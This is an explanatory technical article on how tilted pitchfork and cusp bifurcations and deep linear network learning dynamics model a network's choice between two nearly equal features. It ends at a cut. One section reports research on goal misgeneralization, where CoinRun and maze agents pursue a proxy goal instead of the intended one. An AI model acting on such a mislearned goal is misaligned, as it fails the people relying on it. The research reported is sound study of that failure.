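# The imperfect pitchfork bifurcation as a model of how a neural network chooses between two nearly equal features

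## The problem: two features that predict almost equally well

Several properties of the input may predict the answer a neural network is trained to give, and the network can end up relying on one of them and hardly at all on the rest. When two properties predict almost equally well, two networks with the same design and training data can come to rely on different ones, because training starts from random numbers. One model of this choice is the pitchfork bifurcation from dynamical systems, in which a balanced state gives way to two mirror-image alternatives. A small advantage for one property makes the pitchfork imperfect, so that one alternative is easier to reach than the other.

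*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses the task of telling swans from bears in photographs to illustrate how one set of pictures can allow two rules. Colour alone works on most pictures, while shape is harder to work out but close to perfect. In an invented example where the two features are more closely matched, shape gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 training photographs and colour on 905. Colour fails on polar bears and black swans, and shape may fail on a sleeping swan with its neck folded away.

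Shape and colour are features here, meaning properties of the input that a network can use to predict the target (the correct label). To measure how good a feature is, write the label as +1 for a swan and −1 for a bear, and write each feature the same way, +1 when it points to a swan and −1 when it points to a bear. The predictive strength of a feature is the average of feature times label over the training photographs. Every photograph the feature gets right adds +1 to that average's total and every one it gets wrong adds −1, so the strength is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

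s1 = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 (shape)

s2 = 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81 (colour)

A coin toss has strength 0 and a perfect feature has strength 1. Feature 1 is always the stronger of the two. The relative advantage, δ, is the gap in strength as a share of the stronger feature:

δ = (s1 − s2)/s1 = 0.09/0.90 = 0.10

Only photographs on which shape and colour disagree can favour one feature over the other. The number of these in the thousand ranges from 45, if shape fails only where colour also fails, to 145, if the two never fail together.

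### How training moves the weights

A network computes its answer from the photograph by multiplying and adding with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are across the training set, for instance the average squared difference between the network's output and the label. Gradient descent changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this many thousands of times. Theorists often let the steps shrink towards zero, which turns the sequence of steps into a smooth path that a differential equation describes. In this limit, called gradient flow, nothing random happens after the start, so the starting weights determine everything that follows.

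A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient flow that starts there stays there. The fixed point is stable if gradient flow that starts nearby stays nearby, and unstable if some tiny displacement grows. A saddle is a fixed point from which the loss can fall in some direction, like a mountain pass that is level at the top with valleys on either side.

All of these occur in a very small network. Each feature has its own chain of two weights, and the product of the two is the amount by which that feature counts in the output. If all four weights are zero, the output is zero for every photograph and the squared-error loss is 1. The gradient is also zero, because changing one weight in a chain does nothing while the other is zero. But the loss falls if both weights in a chain grow together, so the all-zero network is at a saddle. Two other saddles occur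 where only one feature counts, with a loss of 0.19 for shape alone and 0.34 for colour alone. If shape and colour make their mistakes independently, the lowest loss is about 0.14. It occurs where the product is 0.66 for shape and 0.33 for colour, and the network is stable there.

Training starts from small random weights because a network with all its weights at zero would never change. The randomness also makes the hidden units (the intermediate computing elements) differ from one another, which matters because identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical. The starting scale, ε, is the typical size of these weights. By chance, they give one feature a larger initial amplitude than the other. The starting spread is how much this difference varies between training runs.

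A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one run. Two runs of the same program with the same seed start from the same weights. In most software the seed also fixes the order of the training examples, but the two can be controlled separately. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used one set of seeds for the weights and another for the shuffling. Seeds can matter a great deal while barely changing the usual scores. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech-recognition model had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings similar to the training data. On a different collection of recordings, their error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the run that had scored best on the first set did worst.

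### The question

Suppose we train many networks that differ only in their seed, keeping the photographs, architecture, starting scale and training procedure the same. What fraction of them adopt shape, the stronger feature, and what does that fraction depend on?

If δ were zero and the features were alike in every other respect, swapping them would change nothing, so the fraction of networks that choose shape would have to be one half. With a large δ and a tiny spread in the starting weights, nearly every network should choose shape. The fraction is harder to predict between these extremes, where a δ of 0.10 and the random starting weights both affect the choice.

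Real features that predict almost equally well are rarely alike in every other respect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The experiments used artificial data with two features, one of which was amplified to make up more of the input signal. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that a five-layer network relied on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time over a hard one that was right 90% of the time. It also found that colour was easier than shape to decode from the upper layers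 of untrained image networks.

The amount of data may matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a compression problem in which a more complicated rule takes longer to describe but can shorten the description of the labels. On their account, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only once there are enough examples for the saving to exceed the rule's extra length. The parameter δ includes none of this. The swan-and-bear network is therefore an idealisation in which shape and colour are equally easy to extract and differ only in strength. This assumption is probably false for actual photographs.

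We also need a way to test which feature a network has adopted. The natural test is to show the trained network pictures on which the features conflict, such as polar bears and black swans, and count how often its answer agrees with shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a feature as a shortcut only relative to another feature, and uses the model's performance on conflicting samples as evidence. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed their test from studies of how children learn words. They gave a network a probe picture, one picture of the same shape and one of the same colour, and recorded how often the network gave the probe the label of the shape match. A rate above one half indicates a lean towards shape.

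That test gives each network a score between 0 and 1, and counting the networks on either side of one half makes most sense if their scores form two groups. Sometimes they do, as when Li and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to judge strings of brackets. In every training example, counting the brackets gave the same answer as checking their nesting. On strings where the two rules disagree, most of the networks fell into a counting cluster or a nesting cluster, and a small third group followed a cruder heuristic. A fork in the road describes this result well. It is a poor description of the more gradual result found by Ritter and colleagues, whose networks all leaned towards shape, by amounts that varied with the seed.

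### Learned first, weighted more, or never learned

Even when people have a test, they use "the network chose shape" to mean three different things. The network may have learned shape before colour, it may give shape more weight when training ends, or it may never have learned colour at all.

In the two-chain network, the seed can determine which feature is learned first without affecting the final weights. If the seed gives shape the head start, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.19 as the shape chain grows, lingers there near the saddle, and then falls to 0.14 when the colour chain grows too. If the seed favours colour strongly enough, the loss falls from 1 to 0.34 and then to 0.14. Both networks finish with weights of 0.66 on shape and 0.33 on colour, so classifying networks by their final weights would count every one as having adopted shape, including those that learned colour first.

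Larger networks can also learn features in an order that has little to do with how useful they are. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) studies networks that combine data from two kinds of sensor. Starting from weights near zero, such a network first reaches a fixed point where it uses one sensor, and later one where it uses both. Which sensor it learns first depends on the statistics of the data, and may not be the one that reduces the loss more. In a toy task in the paper, the network first learned the sensor that reduced the loss less.

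Shah and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of a feature that was never learned. They joined a handwritten digit to each photograph of a car or truck, so that either half of the image was enough to give the label. After training, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's ability to rank the two classes to chance, while shuffling the vehicles did essentially no harm, so the network was using only the digit. In the swan-and-bear example, this would be like shuffling the colours among the photographs and finding that the answers did not change.

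A network that is still near the shape-only saddle when training stops passes the shuffling test just as well as one that could never have learned colour, so claiming that a network could never learn colour requires an argument about where the training path leads. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Hermann and Lampinen trained simple decoders to read features off the inner layers of finished networks, and could often still partly recover a feature that the network was not using to classify. When two features were both perfectly predictive, training sometimes made the neglected one harder to recover than it had been before.

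When learning one feature keeps the network from learning the other, the network makes an exclusive choice. This is the case in which the seed can have a lasting effect. The two-chain network cannot make an exclusive choice without some added form of competition between the features.

### Why it matters which feature wins

A network that relies on shape and a network that relies on colour can score almost the same on ordinary test pictures but behave quite differently on a picture of a polar bear. A well-known example of this problem comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training the coin was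 always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, as skilfully as before. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not.

The two goals had δ = 0. A symmetric model would predict an even split between agents that seek the coin and agents that run right, but Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across multiple seeds. Running right was presumably easier to learn. In another of their experiments, a test of shape against colour similar to the swans and bears, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

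Small differences between the goals during training helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. In the later replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them wherever they were. An agent that ignores coins still bumps into many on its way, so collection rates need to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly above the baseline of 55.50%.

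The maze result is less solid than it first looked. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that changing only the random seed could change the preference. They traced most of the effect to the way images encode colour. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either one. An agent that had learned to use the green channel could then choose a green line over a yellow gem and appear to be following shape.

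Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape drove their agents' behaviour more than colour, the opposite of the original maze experiment. They also trained agents on two goals in succession. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have, which looks like competition between features. But they trained each agent with a single seed, so their results don't show what fraction of runs would have gone the other way.

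*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the problem formally. Training never finds the exact optimum, only a policy within some tolerance of it. The paper proves that if the levels that distinguish two goals make up a share of training no larger than that tolerance, then some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as near-optimal. Its remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play, which makes the rare distinguishing levels more common in training. By design, the theorem does not model which policies the learning process favours, so it shows that the wrong goal is possible but not how often training would produce it.

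## The pitchfork bifurcation and what a small asymmetry does to it

To work out how often training ends with the weaker feature, we need a description of the learning process itself, and the simplest one has a single variable. Let x be a network's lean towards feature 1. When x is positive, shape counts for more than colour in the network's answers. When x is negative, colour counts for more, and at x = 0 they count equally. Suppose for now that the two features are alike in every respect, so that δ = 0. The standard equation for this situation is

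dx/dt = r x − x³

The left-hand side is the rate at which the lean changes during training. If r is positive, a small lean towards shape or colour grows, and if r is negative, any lean shrinks. The −x³ term has little effect while x is small, but it stops the growth once x is large. Replacing x with −x leaves the equation unchanged, because shape and colour are interchangeable.

### Fixed points, stability and the potential

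The lean stops changing wherever the right-hand side is zero. Since r x − x³ = x(r − x²), this happens at x = 0 and, if r is positive, also at x = +√r and x = −√r. To test whether a fixed point x* is stable, move the lean a tiny distance u away from it and keep only the terms proportional to u:

du/dt = (r − 3x*²) u

The displacement dies out if the bracket is negative and grows if it is positive. At x* = 0 the bracket equals r, so the balanced state is stable for negative r and unstable for positive r. At x* = ±√r it equals −2r, so the two leaning states are stable whenever they exist. They appear at r = 0, where the balanced state loses its stability. On a graph of the fixed points against r, a single line splits into three prongs, with the unstable balanced state in the middle, which gives the pitchfork its name.

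We can also picture the equation as motion on a landscape. Define the potential

V(x) = −r x²/2 + x⁴/4

so that dx/dt is minus the slope of V. The lecture notes *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes* suggest imagining a ball that rolls down this curve through honey, which is thick enough to keep the ball from overshooting. For negative r the landscape is one valley with its floor at x = 0. For positive r there is a hill at x = 0 with a valley on either side, each r²/4 lower than the hilltop. V always falls along the ball's path, as the loss does under gradient flow, but V depends only on the lean and is not the loss itself.

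A ball placed exactly on the hilltop would stay there forever. Any displacement grows roughly as e^(rt) until the ball nears a valley floor, so a smaller initial displacement delays the outcome without changing it. With r = 1, a displacement of 0.01 takes about 4.6 units of time to reach a size of order 1, and one a thousand times smaller takes about 11.5.

Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The equation treats shape and colour the same, but every state in which the system can settle favours one of them. Only the full set of outcomes remains symmetric, since each path that ends at shape has a mirror image that ends at colour. In *Dissipative Structures*, a textbook chapter on chemical systems, Kondepudi and Prigogine (2015) attribute the choice between the two states to random fluctuations. Under gradient flow, the sign of the starting lean determines the choice instead.

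### Gradual and abrupt pitchforks

The pitchfork above is supercritical, which means that the leaning states grow continuously out of the balanced one. At r = 0.01 they are only at ±0.1. In the subcritical version the cubic term has the opposite sign:

dx/dt = r x + x³

Now the leaning states sit at ±√(−r), exist only for negative r, and are unstable. The system returns to balance only if it starts between them. As r rises to zero, they close in on x = 0, and once r is positive, any lean keeps growing.

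In real systems, something usually stops the runaway. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), a review, notes that higher-order terms often counterbalance the instability, and that some models of how cells commit to one type use the subcritical form to produce abrupt switching. UC San Diego's *Bifurcations*, a set of physics lecture notes, works through the case with an added −x⁵ term. Stable leaning states exist from r = −1/4 upwards, so between −1/4 and 0 the balanced state and both leaning states are stable. As r rises, a balanced system stays balanced until r passes zero, then jumps to +1 or −1.

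The difference would show up in a population of trained networks. Near a supercritical threshold, the networks would have weak preferences, some for shape and some for colour. Near a subcritical threshold, each network would either be balanced or strongly prefer one feature, with none in between.

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) attached a probe to a neural network during training. The probe was a model that sorted the network's internal states into clusters without affecting the training. The emergence of clusters corresponded to a supercritical pitchfork, and visible symmetry breaking could come orders of magnitude later than the loss of stability. But this result concerns when structure appears in the network's internal states, not which of two competing features the network adopts.

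### Adding the tilt

Now make shape slightly more predictive than colour. The simplest way to represent this is a constant push towards feature 1, the tilt h:

dx/dt = r x − x³ + h

A small asymmetry adds a term −hx to the potential, which lowers it on the shape side and raises it on the colour side. The size of h for a given δ depends on the network and has to be derived from its training equations.

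The balanced state is no longer a fixed point, because at x = 0 the lean now changes at rate h. For negative r there is still only one stable state, at roughly h/|r|. The two-chain swan-and-bear network behaves this way, ending with the same weights whatever the seed. At r = 0 the stable state is at the cube root of h, which is much larger than h when h is small. For example, a tilt of h = 0.05 produces a lean of 0.37.

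For positive r a second stable state may exist. The fixed points satisfy

x³ − r x = h

As x increases, the left-hand side rises to a local peak at a negative x, falls to a trough at a positive x, and then rises for good. A horizontal line at height h crosses this curve once if h is above the peak and three times if it is below. In the borderline case the line just touches the peak, where the slope of the curve, 3x² − r, is zero. That gives r = 3x². Substituting this into the equation for the fixed points gives x³ − 3x³ = h, or −2x³ = h, so

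x = −(h/2)^(1/3)

r = 3(h/2)^(2/3)

The three roots of a cubic with no x² term add up to zero. At this value of r, two of the roots here coincide at −(h/2)^(1/3), so the favoured state is the third root, 2(h/2)^(1/3).

Take h = 0.05. Then h/2 is 0.025 and its cube root is about 0.29. The second stable state appears at r ≈ 0.26. At that moment the favoured state is at about 0.58 and the new pair is at about −0.29. As r increases further, the pair separates into a stable state, which moves towards more negative x, and an unstable one, which moves towards zero. These are the positions for a few values of r, with the tilt fixed at 0.05:

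| r | Stable lean towards feature 1 | Unstable point | Stable lean towards feature 2 | −h/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.050 | none | none | |
| 0 | 0.368 | none | none | |
| 0.257 | 0.585 | −0.292 | −0.292 | −0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.753 | −0.102 | −0.650 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 1.024 | −0.050 | −0.974 | −0.050 |

The simultaneous appearance of a stable and an unstable point is a saddle-node bifurcation. *Elastic snap-through instabilities are governed by geometric symmetries* (2023) uses the same equation to explain how a small asymmetry turns a pitchfork into something that looks locally like a saddle-node. The favoured branch rises smoothly from the left of the graph to the right. The asymmetry has split the pitchfork into this continuous curve and a detached piece.

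*The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) reports a similar shift in a toy neural network. As the model became less symmetric, the bifurcation where the network's state lost stability moved to a larger value of a parameter that controls the nonlinearity of the network's units, just as r = 3(h/2)^(2/3) increases with h.

### Why the weaker feature can still win

Past the threshold, the lean towards shape and the lean towards colour are both stable. At r = 1 and h = 0.05, the floor of the shape valley is at V = −0.30 and the floor of the colour valley is at V = −0.20. The colour valley is shallower, but a ball that rolls into it cannot get out, so a network following this equation could settle on colour and stay there for as long as training continued, even though shape is the better feature.

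The unstable point between the valleys is the basin boundary. Starting leans above it lead to shape and those below it lead to colour. Near x = 0 the cubic term is tiny, so the boundary is roughly where r x + h = 0, which gives

x ≈ −h/r

The approximation is very accurate at r = 1 but poor when the colour state first appears, where the true boundary is exactly one and a half times as far from zero as the approximate one. It is accurate when h² is much smaller than r³.

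Without a tilt, the boundary is at zero, and every network that starts with a lean towards colour ends with colour. The tilt moves the boundary, so networks that start between −h/r and 0 end with shape despite their initial lean. With r = 1 and h = 0.05, a network that starts at −0.04 ends at shape, but one that starts at −0.06 still ends at colour. How many networks end at colour despite the tilt depends on how h/r compares with the spread of starting points.

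Nené, Rivington and Zaikin (2018), in *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions*, simulated this equation with random noise as a model of how cells choose between two fates. In one set of runs, they held r at 1 and started the system on either the favoured or the unfavoured branch. Once the system was on a branch, the size of the tilt did not affect the percentage of runs that ended on the favoured branch, at least over the range of tilts and at the noise level they used.

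A large enough tilt does remove the unfavoured state. Solving the threshold equation for h gives the critical tilt

h_c = 2(r/3)^(3/2)

which is about 0.385 at r = 1. This is nearly eight times the tilt in the example. Beyond it, every network ends with shape, whatever its starting weights.

### Hysteresis and the cusp

When r = 1, the system shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. If the tilt h starts strongly negative, colour is the better feature and the system leans towards colour. As h rises slowly through zero, shape becomes the better feature, but the colour state still exists and the system stays in it. The colour state disappears at h = 0.385, and the lean jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. If h then falls slowly, the system stays at shape until h = −0.385. Between these two values, the system can favour either feature, depending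 on its history. When r is negative, the lean follows the same path whether h rises or falls.

The UC San Diego notes describe the same loop in a magnet, where x is the magnetisation and h is an external magnetic field. Below a critical temperature, the magnet can stay magnetised against the field until the field becomes strong enough to flip it. If neural networks worked like this, adding a few polar bears to the photographs halfway through training might not undo a preference for colour, even though the same pictures would have prevented it if they had been there from the start.

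The thresholds for all values of r and h together form a curve in the (r, h) plane:

27h² = 4r³

In the (r, h) plane, the curve that separates one equilibrium from three has two branches, one for positive h and one for negative h, which meet at the origin in a sharp point called a cusp. The wedge between the branches has two stable states and an unstable one, and outside the wedge there is a single stable state. The symmetric pitchfork is a path along the middle of the wedge, with h = 0. Raising r at a fixed positive h takes the system into the wedge through its upper edge, and raising h at a fixed positive r takes it across both edges.

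A network has a very large number of weights, but the cusp equation has only one variable. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) explains when a large system reduces to this equation. At the critical point, small displacements must neither grow nor shrink to first order in exactly one direction, and must grow or shrink in every other direction. With some further conditions, including a nonzero cubic term, motion along that one direction follows the cusp equation near the critical point, and the rest of the system behaves in a simple way around it.

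The theorem applies only near one point, and networks may not meet its conditions. In the two-chain network, doubling one weight in a chain and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so equally good weights form curves. Displacements along these curves neither grow nor shrink. Before applying the theorem, we would have to remove such directions, for example by fixing a quantity that training conserves.

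A constant h is also only one form that an asymmetry can take. Suppose the equation has an extra term a x², which favours feature 1 on both sides of balance:

dx/dt = r x + a x² − x³

Measuring the lean from a/3 instead of zero removes the x² term and gives back the tilted equation, with r replaced by r + a²/3 and a tilt of r a/3 + 2a³/27, which changes with r. The balanced state remains a fixed point, and its stability still changes at r = 0. The toy network in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* had a small asymmetry of this kind. The cubic coefficient in its potential, which corresponds to the x² term, was about a tenth of the quartic one.

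### Tilt, head start and noise

Networks may favour shape for reasons other than a tilt. The starting weights may tend to favour it, and random disturbances during training, called noise, may push the lean either way. Both are easy to confuse with a tilt if we see only the fraction of networks that choose each feature.

A head start changes x at time zero and leaves the equation alone. A tilt changes the equation and acts throughout training. While x is small enough for the cubic term to be negligible, the solution from a starting lean x₀ is

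x(t) = (x₀ + h/r) e^(rt) − h/r

The sign of x₀ + h/r determines the outcome, so a tilt of h has the same effect as adding h/r to the starting lean x₀. If we shrink x₀ towards zero and keep h and r fixed, the tilt eventually determines the outcome of every run. Without a tilt, shrinking x₀ only delays the outcome, and a run that started on the colour side still ends there.

The average starting lean can even favour the weaker feature. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour is easier than shape to decode from untrained image networks, which suggests that the starting leans in such networks may be centred on the colour side of zero. If so, part of the tilt towards shape would offset this initial lean towards colour.

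The equation that *Dissipative Structures* gives for any system with a twofold symmetry has separate terms for a steady bias and a random force. The random force has no preferred direction, and in a network it could come from the order of the training examples. Early in training, a small random push may be enough to move the system across the basin boundary. Later, the push has to lift the system over a barrier, which in the example with r = 1 is 0.20 high from the colour side and 0.30 from the shape side.

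In a network as simple as the two-chain one, pairs of training runs without noise could separate these influences. The second network in each pair starts from the same weights as the first, but with those of the shape and colour chains swapped, so its starting lean is exactly opposite. The two networks then end with different features unless there is a tilt, in which case both end with shape if their starting leans are smaller than h/r in size. Swapping the weights cancels any average head start, so the fraction of pairs that agree reflects the tilt alone.

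### Where the model comes from

The oldest well-known example of a pitchfork comes from engineering. If you press on the ends of a straight rod, it stays straight until the force reaches a critical load, then bows to one side or the other. *Euler Buckling* (2018) recounts how Leonhard Euler found this load in 1757. The paper builds on work by Martin Golubitsky and David Schaeffer, who analysed the problem with singularity theory, the branch of mathematics that also classifies the cusp. A real rod is never perfectly straight, and its slight bend has the same effect as the tilt.

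The idea that a weak influence can select a branch owes much to the study of chemical systems kept far from equilibrium by a constant supply of energy or reactants. According to Reis (2025), in *Gravity-Induced Symmetry Breaking in Chemical Gardens*, Dilip Kondepudi, Ilya Prigogine and G. Nelson developed a theory in the 1980s of how an external field, such as gravity, can favour one of the patterns that become possible at a bifurcation. Kondepudi and Prigogine (1983) argued that such systems can be very sensitive to gravity because their response depends on a square root or cube root of the interaction energy. They also calculated how weak a field can be before the system's own random fluctuations mask its effect.

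In the tilted pitchfork, the second stable state appears together with an unstable one, at a distance of 3(h/2)^(1/3) from the favoured state, where h is the tilt. Because this gap scales as the cube root of h, a tilt a thousand times weaker makes it only ten times smaller.

Reis applied the theory to the plant-like tubes that grow when a metal salt is dropped into a silicate solution. They grow upwards on Earth and in random directions in orbit. Reis used gravity as h and estimated that the tubes grow upwards once gravity exceeds about 10⁻⁵ metres per second squared, roughly a millionth of its strength on Earth, provided fluctuations remain negligible.

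Neural networks do not necessarily share this sensitivity. In the chemical theory, the system begins in its only stable state and r then rises past the threshold, so without noise the system follows the favoured branch. A network whose r is already positive when training starts does not go through this gradual change, and its random initial weights may put it on the wrong side of −h/r.

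## How a deep linear network learns a stronger feature before a weaker one

For most networks, the training equations that would give the tilt h are too complicated to solve, but linear networks are an exception. Each unit in a linear network outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single layer could compute the same function as the whole network. Training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a network with one hidden layer, which has depth L = 2 because it has two layers of weights.

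### Splitting the data into modes

Suppose a network is told whether an animal is tall and whether it has claws, and has to predict whether it is heavy and whether it eats meat. Tall animals tend to be heavy, clawed animals tend to eat meat, and no other pair of these traits is related. Each trait is coded as +1 or −1. The average of "tall" times "heavy" is s1, and the average of "clawed" times "eats meat" is s2. The averages of "tall" times "eats meat" and "clawed" times "heavy" are zero.

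Each pairing is a mode, a direction in the input matched with a direction in the output. In real data the pairs are rarely this simple, and an input direction might be a blend such as "tall and clawed". The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, finds the pairs from the table of input-output averages and gives each one a strength. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and all varying by the same amount, so the table of averages contains everything about the data that affects training.

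A network can't have more modes than outputs, so a network that learns a single label for the swans and bears has only one mode. If shape and colour were uncorrelated, that mode would have strength √(s1² + s2²). An ordinary linear network would then learn the two features together, weighted in the proportion s1 to s2, and there would be no choice between them for the seed to influence. The two-chain network avoids this by giving each feature its own weights. With uncorrelated features, each of its chains follows the same equation as one of Saxe and colleagues' modes.

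The shape and colour in the example agree on at least 855 of the 1,000 photographs, so their correlation is at least 0.71. In the two-chain network, this correlation adds a term to the equations through which the growth of one chain slows the other. The rest of this section leaves that term out to isolate the effect of a difference in strength.

### Cooperation and competition

Let a1 be the list of weights from "tall" to the hidden units, and b1 the list of weights from the hidden units to "heavy". Let a2 and b2 be the same for claws and meat. The dot product a1·b1 multiplies the two lists unit by unit and adds up the results, which gives the total effect of "tall" on the network's guess about heaviness. Under gradient flow,

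τ da1/dt = (s1 − a1·b1) b1 − (a1·b2) b2

τ db1/dt = (s1 − a1·b1) a1 − (a2·b1) a2

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The equations for the second mode have the same form.

Saxe and colleagues call the first term in each equation cooperative. As long as a1·b1 is below s1, this term moves a1 in the direction of b1 and b1 in the direction of a1, so the two lists grow together and line up. Each list grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so growth is very slow when both are tiny. The second term is competitive. It shrinks a1·b2, the effect of "tall" on the guess about meat, which should be zero. The modes therefore end up using patterns of hidden units that don't overlap.

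The competition is over hidden units. When there are enough of them, both modes eventually reach their full strength.

### The S-shaped learning curve

If the two modes start out on patterns of hidden units that don't overlap, the competitive terms are zero and remain zero throughout training. The lists within a mode then point the same way, and a single number for each list describes its size. For a mode of strength s,

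τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The product u = ab is the mode's weight in the output. By the product rule,

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

The equations also keep a² − b² constant, since a² and b² change at the same rate. If both weights start close to zero, this difference is always close to zero, so a and b are nearly equal once they have grown. Then a² + b² is nearly 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

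This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it runs out of food. Its solution from a starting value u0 is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u0 − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

While u is small it grows as e^(2st/τ), but a quantity that starts at a millionth of its final size can grow exponentially for a long time before anyone notices. The curve looks flat, then rises steeply, then levels off at s. (There is one exception. If a and b start exactly equal and opposite, both shrink to zero and the mode never leaves the saddle.)

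Rearranging the solution gives the time for u to rise from u0 to within u0 of its final value:

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/u0)

A mode reaches half its final strength in half this time. With two layers of weights of typical size ε, u0 is about ε². The full time depends only weakly on u0 because of the logarithm. For s = 1, it is about 13.8τ from u0 = 10⁻⁶ and 27.6τ from u0 = 10⁻¹². It depends more directly on strength, and a mode half as strong takes about twice as long.

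This gives the stronger feature its advantage, but the advantage acts differently from the tilt in the pitchfork equation. The tilt pushes the lean towards feature 1 even when the lean is zero, whereas two products that start at exactly zero stay there, however strong their features are. If both products start slightly above zero, their ratio u1/u2 grows as e^(2(s1−s2)t/τ) while they remain small.

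### How well the formula fits simulated networks

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. They generated the features by passing values down a five-level branching tree, with a 10% flip probability, so that patterns on nearby branches had similar features. The network had 32 hidden units and started with mode strengths of about 10⁻⁶. They compared the formula with simulations of a linear and a nonlinear network. The linear network started from small random weights, without the modes being assigned to separate hidden patterns. The nonlinear network had hidden units whose response was no longer proportional to their input when the input was large.

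The formula approximated both the linear and the nonlinear network reasonably well. The simulated modes also rose in S-shaped curves, but they took longer than predicted to reach half strength, a delay the researchers measured over 100 random starts. They attribute the delay to competition between modes that start out overlapping and, in the nonlinear network, also to the flattening response. They warn that the formula's agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

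When two features predict almost equally well, a small delay can matter as much as the difference in strength. In the formula, a 1% advantage shortens the learning time by only about 1%. If the delay varied between runs by more than that, the order in which the network learns the two features would vary too, even if the average learning curves matched the formula closely.

### Two nearly equal strengths

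To see how much of a lead a small advantage gives, we set s1 = 1 and start both modes at u0 = 10⁻⁶, with time in units of τ.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger mode reaches half strength | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Weaker mode reaches half strength | 7.62 | 6.97 |
| Gap | 0.71 | 0.065 |
| Weaker mode's progress when the stronger is half learned | 22% | 47% |

The stronger mode takes about 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. At δ = 0.1 the gap is a third of this, so the two curves overlap heavily. At δ = 0.01 they are almost the same curve. In both cases the network learns the stronger feature first, but at no point has it learned one feature and not the other.

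Smaller starting weights widen the gap, but slowly. For the stronger mode to be 90% learned while the weaker one is still at 10%, the starting product must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.01 it must be below about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which requires weights too small for the 32-bit numbers commonly used in training. This assumes that both modes start from the same value. Unequal random starts can close the gap or reverse it.

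Extra layers separate the modes far more effectively. For a network of depth L whose weights start out equal within each mode, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

With L = 2, this is the logistic equation again. With L = 3, early growth is proportional to u^(4/3) instead of u, so a small product grows much more slowly at first and then rises more abruptly. From the same starting product of 10⁻⁶, the stronger mode reaches half strength after about 99 time units, and a mode 10% weaker after about 110. The gap is now 11 units, while the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 2. Even at δ = 0.01, the gap is about 1 unit, half the rise time.

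The order can also disappear. Suppose that the second-layer weight b starts large and the first-layer weight a starts near zero. Then a² + b² is roughly constant for as long as a stays small compared with b, and the equation for u becomes

τ du/dt ≈ b²(s − u)

In lazy learning, every mode covers half the distance to its target in the same time, (τ/b²) ln 2, whatever its strength. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found exact solutions for the cases between lazy learning and rich learning, where modes follow S-shaped curves. In these solutions, a mode's rate depends on its strength s through √(s² + λ²/4), where λ is the imbalance between the layers. When λ = 0, a mode with s = 0.9 has a rate 10% lower than a mode with s = 1. When λ = 4, its rate is only 2% lower.

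So the network is guaranteed to learn the stronger feature first only if its weights start out small overall and roughly balanced across layers.

### Room for only one mode

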